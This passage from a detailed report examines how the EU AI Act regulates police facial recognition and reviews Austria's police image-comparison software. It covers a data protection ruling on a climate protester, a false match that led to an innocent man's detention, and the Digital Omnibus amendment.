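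| Point | Council's paper, December 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Offences that justify a live search | 19 entries | 16 entries; computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods are gone |
| Deadline for requesting approval in urgent cases | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Impact assessment in urgent cases | Can follow later | Must come first |
| Who approves | A judicial authority | A judicial or an independent administrative authority |
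| Live searches for missing persons | Only for specific victims of certain crimes | Allowed |
| Retrospective identification | High-risk, with notice to the authorities | High-risk, with approval required in some cases |

EDRi's guide for activists misstates one of these concessions. It says the police can skip the impact assessment in urgent cases, but Article 5(2) lets them postpone only the registration.

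Raising EDRi's main and more basic objection, its policy adviser Ella Jakubowska said it was hard to be excited about a law that had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition". Legally, the Act restricts the practice, since a police force that scans faces in the street without a national law allowing it now clearly breaks EU law. But EDRi also points out that no EU country had explicitly allowed the practice before, so its earlier worry that the Act would serve as a blueprint remains.

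EDRi calls the exceptions wide, while the Vienna group epicenter.works describes them as narrow and subject to strict conditions. Even so, epicenter.works wanted Austria not to pass any law that would use them.

Patrick Breyer, then still an MEP, feared permanent scanning. He wrote in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that more than 6,000 people are wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences, so governments could justify watching any public space at any time. This is hard to reconcile with Article 5(3), because a warrant shows that the police want someone, but not that the person is likely to be in a particular place at a particular time. EDRi concludes in its own guide that the police could not scan a city centre just in case a suspect turned up there. However, the Act sets no maximum duration for a search and no limit on how many people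 the police may look for at once. A permissive national law and an accommodating judge could bring a country some way towards what Breyer describes.

Article 5(2) allows live identification only to "confirm" the identity of "the specifically targeted individual". EDRi, following the law professor Douwe Korff, infers from the word "confirm" that the police must already know whom they are looking for, which would rule out fishing expeditions. However, the third exception mentions the "localisation or identification" of a suspect, and a government could argue that identifying someone includes finding out who they are.

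### The weaker rules on retrospective identification

The Act does not ban retrospective identification. The rules for the police are in Article 26(10), and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the full text. When the police search for a person suspected or convicted of "a criminal offence", they need approval from a judicial authority or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They can request it in advance or up to 48 hours later. Each use must be limited to what is strictly necessary to investigate a specific offence. The police must record each use in the case file and report on their use of such systems every year.

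The police need no approval for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect if it rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera films a stranger breaking a shop window, for example, the police could compare her face with their database without approval. Once they know her name, they would need permission to trace her through footage from a railway station. Hahn's complaint that the police can use the technology without a court's approval is therefore correct for the first search, and can be correct for the second, since an administrative authority may give the permission instead. The exception for initial identification probably covers a large share of everyday police use, because identifying an unknown person is one of the main reasons to run such a search.

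Breyer was also right about petty offences. Article 26(10) has no list of crimes and no minimum sentence, so the police could use face recognition against graffiti sprayers or, as he warned, against homeless people accused of trespassing.

In AlgorithmWatch's statement *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024) argue that a vague reference to the "threat" of an offence can now be enough to justify a search. This is partly true. Article 26(10) forbids untargeted use that has no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a missing person or a threat of an offence. The threat must be "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable", so a vague reference is not enough, but the threat can be of any offence, however minor. The sentence also only prohibits searches without such a link and does not make every search with one lawful. The same paragraph ties each use to the investigation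 of a specific offence.

In April 2024 a coalition that included EDRi, AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and Amnesty International published a joint analysis, AlgorithmWatch's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). epicenter.works is not among the named contributors. The coalition objects that suspicion of any crime is a lower threshold than the one in EU data protection law. But Article 26(10) expressly leaves the data protection directive for the police in force, so the higher threshold still applies. The danger is that police will treat the AI Act's conditions as the only ones they have to meet.

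Because the two sets of rules differ so much, it matters where real-time identification ends. Article 3(42) defines it as identification "without a significant delay" and includes "limited short delays", so that the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment. The Act does not say how many minutes or hours count as significant. A police force that searches an hour-old recording of a demonstration might argue that the 16 offences and the four-year threshold do not apply.

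Even the weaker rules do not apply yet. EDRi expected them to take effect in mid-2026, but an amendment that year delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. EDRi also argued that retrospective identification by the police was effectively banned until states had adapted their laws. Article 26(10) does not support this. It lets states pass stricter laws, but unlike the rules on live identification, it does not require a national law before police can use the technology.

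### National security and migration

Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public authority or a private company runs them. The Council's paper had left national security to the member states in general terms, but its explicit exemption for AI systems covered only military and defence purposes. The final text added national security to that exemption.

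The coalition warns in its joint analysis that a government could invoke national security to introduce biometric mass surveillance without any of the Act's safeguards. The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, since a camera system that police also use to find robbers would come under the Act. But the coalition found no clear national procedures for checking whether a claimed threat is real. It argues that EU law requires a case-by-case assessment instead of a blanket exemption. The Court of Justice's 2020 decision on data retention gives this argument some support, because it set limits even where national security was at stake.

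Migration authorities received a long transition period. According to the joint analysis, AI systems that form part of large EU databases do not have to comply until 2030. These databases include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and the Schengen Information System. Statewatch gives the date as "at least 2031"; a deadline at the very end of 2030 would be consistent with both.

In 2025 epicenter.works told the Austrian magazine Tagebuch that the Act had introduced a "parallel rulebook for migrants" and that the many exemptions for national security and migration disabled the law at its most sensitive points. It objected to the transition period because authorities could use the time to try things out. The group said that once a technology was established, its existing use could justify using it on anyone in Europe. The article, *Wie KI Geflüchtete entrechtet* (2025), does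 not name the person who spoke for the group.

Several provisions support the phrase. Employers may not use emotion recognition on staff, but the police may still use it on asylum seekers, for instance as a lie detector. Migration authorities register their high-risk systems only in a closed section of the EU database, so journalists and the people affected cannot look them up. EDRi adds that the ban on live identification does not cover borders or migration detention centres. The negotiators did, however, classify tools for examining asylum applications and assessing travellers' risk as high-risk. This will give migrants some protection under the Act, though for the big databases it will come years late.

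### What the critics counted as gains

epicenter.works told Tagebuch that the Act's basic idea was a good approach to a responsible use of AI in society. AlgorithmWatch reached a similar verdict in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Act* (2025), which calls the law an important initiative "with major flaws".

In its joint analysis, the coalition credits its lobbying with two results. Public authorities must register the high-risk systems they use, a duty the first draft placed only on suppliers. Many users of high-risk systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them, although the Act does not explicitly oblige them to prevent the harms they find. EDRi welcomed the ban on scraping faces from the internet for recognition databases and the right to complain to a national authority about illegal uses. It valued most the principle that some uses of AI are incompatible with a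 democratic society and that the law must ban them, a principle that industry and conservative politicians had opposed.

EDRi's guide counts it as a gain that the Act treats remote biometric identification by companies and non-police authorities as already prohibited, but the text does not clearly do so. The guide relies on recital 39, which notes only that national data protection authorities have issued decisions against such uses. That will help anyone who complains about a supermarket's cameras, but the complaint would have to rely on data protection law. AlgorithmWatch, by contrast, criticised the Act for placing no restrictions on facial recognition by private companies.

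Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them.

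## Police facial recognition in Austria and the Digital Omnibus

Austria's interior ministry says its police do not use live facial recognition. Since 2019, however, they have used software to compare stored pictures of unknown suspects with their own photo records. The AI Act's rules on this kind of retrospective identification will not apply until December 2027, so epicenter.works has fought the practice under older data protection law. In July 2026 the Austrian data protection authority ruled that the police lacked a sufficient legal basis for it.

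### The image-comparison software

The police call the method "digital image comparison". An officer uses a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a surveillance camera still, and the software compares the face with photos in the central identification records. Banks and transport companies hand over many of the suspect pictures voluntarily, and the police can seize others under the code of criminal procedure, as Stephanie Angerer explained in the Kurier article that ran alongside Trautmann's.

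In March 2020 the database covered more than 600,000 people, according to VOL.AT's *Data Protection Advocates Criticize Use of Facial Recognition at Climate Demonstration*. epicenter.works put the share at over 8 per cent of the population, but 600,000 is less than 7 per cent of Austria's roughly nine million inhabitants, so the group's figure is right only if the database has grown considerably since.

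Karl Nehammer (2021), then interior minister, told Parliament that the software shows up to 30 people whose similarity scores exceed a threshold. An officer decides whether one of them is the suspect. Nearly everyone on a full list is therefore the wrong person, or everyone if the suspect is not in the records. By 24 June 2021 the police had searched for 2,208 people in 1,574 cases.

Angerer says the software was introduced in 2019, while epicenter.works says the police have used it since 2020. Regular operation at the Federal Criminal Police Office began on 1 August 2020, according to an Austrian parliamentary question, so the earlier date may refer to a trial. The ministry bought the program, FaceVACS-DBScan, from Atos, with Cognitec as subcontractor. The algorithm is a trade secret that even the ministry does not know.

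The police relied on Section 75 of the Security Police Act, which in general terms allows them to compare identification data. They say they use the software only when they suspect an intentional criminal offence by an unknown person, that they search only after the offence, and that a human always makes the identification. Angerer gives the example of a robbery at a Vienna jeweller's in December 2011. The robbers had dressed as women, but the software helped the police identify one of them from surveillance pictures.

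The first limit, suspicion of an intentional offence, is weak because it covers shoplifting and bicycle theft as well as murder. Members of Parliament asked the next interior minister, Gerhard Karner (2024), how the police check that a search is proportionate for each type of offence. He replied that they kept no statistics on this and that they always checked for suspicion of an intentional offence.

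Lohninger's known objections to the software, which Angerer reported, concern fundamental rights and discrimination. Every search does include hundreds of thousands of people with no connection to the case. Karner told Parliament that there was no danger of racial profiling because the system does not narrow its searches by skin colour, sex or nationality.

That rules out one kind of discrimination, but the software could still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. The choice of database also matters. The question to Karner concerned a plan to connect the facial recognition system to the central register of foreigners. A search could then bring up foreign nationals simply because they are registered as foreigners, while most Austrians would not be in either database.

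### The protest case

Between 27 and 29 March 2023, police in Vienna arrested about 140 people around a demonstration against a gas industry conference. Like many others, a protester known publicly as N. refused to identify himself, and officers photographed him on the spot. They later ran a photo through facial recognition software and opened an investigation against him. Prosecutors dropped the cases against all 165 activists they had investigated over the protest.

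N. learned about the search only when he asked the police how they had used his data. epicenter.works then filed a complaint on his behalf with the data protection authority.

The complaint relied on Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection directive for police and prosecutors. According to epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, the complaint made two main points. First, the directive requires national law to state the aims and purposes of police data processing and the kinds of data involved, but Section 75 originated in the management of fingerprint records and does not mention facial recognition. Second, biometric data used to identify someone needs special protection. The police cited their internal technical and organisational measures, but the group replied that the law itself must contain the safeguards.

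A ministry can change an internal instruction without asking Parliament, and people who do not know about the instruction can hardly complain that an officer ignored it. Here the group cites Article 11 of the directive, which covers automated decisions. The police deny making such decisions, but Article 10 also requires safeguards for biometric data, regardless of who makes the final decision.

The authority upheld the complaint. It called automated face matching particularly intrusive and found that current law does not provide a sufficient basis for it, according to News.at's *Einsatz von Gesichtserkennung bei Klimademo rechtswidrig* (2026). It listed possible safeguards: a restriction to certain offences or urgent cases, prior approval by a court or independent body, strict rules on access and data security, and checks for less intrusive methods and for discrimination.

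epicenter.works concludes that every search since 2020 that relied only on Section 75 was unlawful. This follows from the authority's reasoning, though the decision itself concerns one man's complaint. It was also not yet final when the Austrian news agency APA reported it on 26 July 2026. The police had four weeks to appeal to the Federal Administrative Court, and there appears to have been no public report of an appeal.

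The AI Act might have given N. less protection. It requires no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect, and police could argue that finding out N.'s name counted as this. A court might even decide that the Act's rules on remote identification did not apply, because officers had photographed him face to face. But the Act leaves the police directive in force, so N. could still have relied on it.

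According to Angerer, Nehammer gave an assurance in 2019, in the software's early days, that the police would use it only after a crime and not during ongoing demonstrations. The search for N. was consistent with this because it took place after the protest. But a protester who fears being identified will hardly care whether the police compare the picture that afternoon or the following week.

N. told APA that the possibility of suddenly facing prosecution after such a demonstration stays in his mind and has a deterrent effect. His account directly supports the campaigners' argument about protest, although he was describing a general fear of prosecution, and facial recognition is only part of that.

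The group's public statements on the case came from its policy adviser Sebastian Kneidinger and its spokeswoman Elisabeth Kury, not from Lohninger. Kneidinger wants the police to stop using the software for now and calls for a clear law on when they may use it and how the people affected must be protected. His demands fall short of the complete ban on retrospective identification that epicenter.works had called for in September 2023. They also carry a risk for the campaigners, since a new law could give the practice a secure legal basis. Kury appealed to the Social Democrats and the liberal NEOS, who had criticised the software in opposition and now govern with the conservative ÖVP, which runs the interior ministry.

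The group's account of the case has not always been accurate. In October 2025 it told the Commission that a climate activist had been "detained after a wrongful identification via facial recognition", citing the article on N. But N. had attended the protest, and the police stopped and photographed him before they used the software, which identified him correctly. "Wrongful" would be defensible if it meant unlawful, but the next example in the same sentence is a false match, so most readers will take it to mean mistaken. The group also told APA that the police had misidentified other people and opened proceedings against some who had not been at the protest. VOL.AT attributes this claim to the group and gives no details of those cases.

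### Two months in custody after a false match

The best-documented Austrian facial recognition error occurred in a counterfeiting investigation. *Falsche Beschuldigung aufgrund fehlerhafter Gesichtserkennung* (Scherak, 2024), a parliamentary question by a NEOS politician, reports that a suspected gang used counterfeit money in supermarkets in the province of Styria on 23 May 2023. A surveillance camera filmed a suspect. On 2 June the police compared two pictures of him with their records, and the software wrongly matched them to an Austrian man who had nothing to do with the crime.

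Investigators took him for the head of the gang, and the Graz public prosecutor's office issued an international arrest warrant. Serbian authorities arrested him that autumn. He spent two months in custody before Serbia transferred him to Vienna, where he proved his innocence, according to epicenter.works.

The group dated the case to 2019 in its December 2024 position paper and to 2023 in its submission to the Commission. Both papers cite the same newspaper article, so they refer to the same case, and the ministry's records show that 2023 is correct.

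It is less clear what the police told the prosecutors. The interior ministry first gave a match rate of 76.54 per cent, while the justice ministry gave 85 per cent, a discrepancy that NEOS raised in Parliament. Karner then gave 76.64 per cent and said that the prosecutors had received the same figure. In response to a question from MPs, he also denied that investigators had told the prosecutors that anything above 80 per cent was very reliable. If prosecutors had relied on that threshold, the 85 per cent figure would have made a doubtful match seem very reliable.

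Both figures are similarity scores, not the probability that the man was the suspect. In a database of 600,000 people, an innocent person may look very similar. Poor pictures make identification harder, and Karner listed bad lighting, turned heads and partly covered faces among the things that affect results. Asked about the software's accuracy, he said the ministry evaluated the results continuously, but he gave no overall rate. In an earlier answer, Karner (2023) said that officers also edit pictures before the comparison to improve the results, and conceded that image quality would always have some influence.

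Karner's main defence is that a detective always checks the result, and that further measures need an order from prosecutors or approval from a judge. But these checks did not protect this man. epicenter.works says there was no other evidence and no incriminating statement against him. If so, the officials who were supposed to catch the software's mistake had little to check besides the two pictures. A useful safeguard would be to require independent evidence, such as proof that a suspect was in the area, before anyone requests an arrest warrant.

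This case shows how serious a single mistake can be, even when the police search only stored pictures and have time to check them. One case among thousands of searches cannot establish how often such mistakes happen, and the ministry has published no count of false leads.

### Keeping live identification out of Austria

On 10 December 2024, epicenter.works called on Austria not to pass any law that would allow real-time identification. The police may not use the AI Act's exceptions without a national law, so Parliament can meet this demand by not passing one.

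epicenter.works based its main legal argument on a Constitutional Court ruling of 11 December 2019 about section control, a system of motorway cameras that calculates drivers' average speed between two points. The court objected to rules that gave security authorities access to the data because the rules affected many people, whether or not they had done anything wrong. It also said the rules could create a "feeling of surveillance" that discourages people from exercising other rights, such as freedom of assembly. The group argued that cameras in a densely populated city centre would raise far more sensitive questions than motorway cameras.

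The comparison is apt in that both systems record everyone who passes. Faces are more personal than number plates, and people can leave a car at home. But the ruling would not automatically invalidate a future law on live identification. The AI Act requires prior approval in most cases and limits on time and place, and the court would have to decide whether these safeguards make enough of a difference. Daniela Birnbauer, an Austrian lawyer whom Angerer interviewed, expected a draft law on AI in public spaces sooner or later and pointed out that it would have to survive review by the country's highest courts.

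The group also cited a statement to the Council in which Austria called the Act's exceptions for live identification "too far-reaching" and incompatible with its understanding of proportionate interference with fundamental rights. epicenter.works presents this as Austria's position during the negotiations, but the Council document has a 2024 number, so the statement came after the deal of December 2023. Austria probably attached it to the Council's formal adoption of the Act in May 2024, too late to change the text. The statement is still useful to campaigners, because a government that proposed using the exceptions would have to explain why it had changed its mind.

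Despite the statement, not all of the government opposed facial recognition. In August 2024 Karner told Parliament that the Act's rules on retrospective identification broadly matched the position his ministry had taken in talks with the finance and justice ministries. So Austria could object to live scanning while its interior ministry welcomed the looser rules for the software it already used.

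Karner said in June 2023 that there were no plans for cameras with live facial recognition. Austria had no law permitting them in December 2024 and does not appear to have passed one since. In July 2026 the data protection authority could not find an adequate legal basis even for comparing stored pictures.

Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires each country to give enforcement over police use of biometric systems to its data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions of independence. In Austria the obvious candidate is the Datenschutzbehörde, which decided N.'s case. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), lists artificial intelligence among its subjects, but this alone does not establish that the authority has enforcement powers under the Act.

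### The Digital Omnibus

In Brussels, epicenter.works also centred its argument on missing authorities. In autumn 2025 the Commission asked for evidence on how to simplify the EU's digital laws. The group replied on 14 October, five weeks before the proposals appeared, with its *Response to the Commission’s call for evidence for the Digital Omnibus* (2025), which is signed in the organisation's name, not Lohninger's.

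The group rejected the idea that regulation was holding back European technology and instead blamed missed opportunities in public funding, ineffective procurement, a shortage of digital skills and a lack of long-term political vision. On the AI Act, it pointed out that most member states were late in setting up supervisory authorities and that many had nobody to enforce even the rules that already applied. It argued that a law nobody enforces can hardly be an excessive burden, and cited the two Austrian cases and Hungary's use of AI-assisted surveillance as examples.

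epicenter.works supported some simplification of cyberattack reporting, with standard formats and a single contact point for several laws, as long as companies still had to report as much as before. It was more worried about digital identity, the field where Lohninger has received most of his recent appointments. Under current rules, companies must register what information they want to request from a user's identity wallet, and the wallet warns the user if a company asks for more. The Commission wanted to reduce the cost of complying with these rules "while keeping the same standards". The group feared that weaker registration would leave users to judge every request themselves, and that many would click "yes", as they do with cookie banners.

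The Commission presented the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The Austrian Datenschutzbehörde (2025) compared it to a *Sammelnovelle*, the Austrian term for a single bill that amends several laws. One proposal concerned the AI Act, and another concerned data protection and related laws.

The Commission argued that the AI Act's high-risk rules should be postponed because companies could not prepare properly while technical standards were unfinished and many countries had not yet named their authorities. Its critics relied on some of the same facts, but epicenter.works had concluded from the delays that governments should act faster.

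Lawmakers largely followed the Commission on this point. The amendment to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, one day after APA reported the ruling in N.'s case. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From 2 December 2026, it also bans apps that create fake nude images of real people, and it bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material from the same date. The delay does not affect the ban on live identification by the police, which was already in force.

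The Commission's argument is reasonable for a manufacturer that has to prove its software meets an unfinished technical standard. It is much weaker for the police, whose duties to seek approval for some retrospective searches and to document them do not depend on such a standard. The amendment also postponed these duties by 16 months because they belong to the high-risk rules.

The amendment did not settle the proposed changes to data protection law, which need separate agreement between Parliament and the Council. The Commission wanted, among other things, to narrow what counts as personal data in some situations and make such data easier to use for developing AI. In October 2025, epicenter.works had warned against weakening the General Data Protection Regulation, which it regards as a response to American mass surveillance and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Changes to that regulation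 would not by themselves overturn N.'s victory, because his complaint relied on the separate directive for the police.
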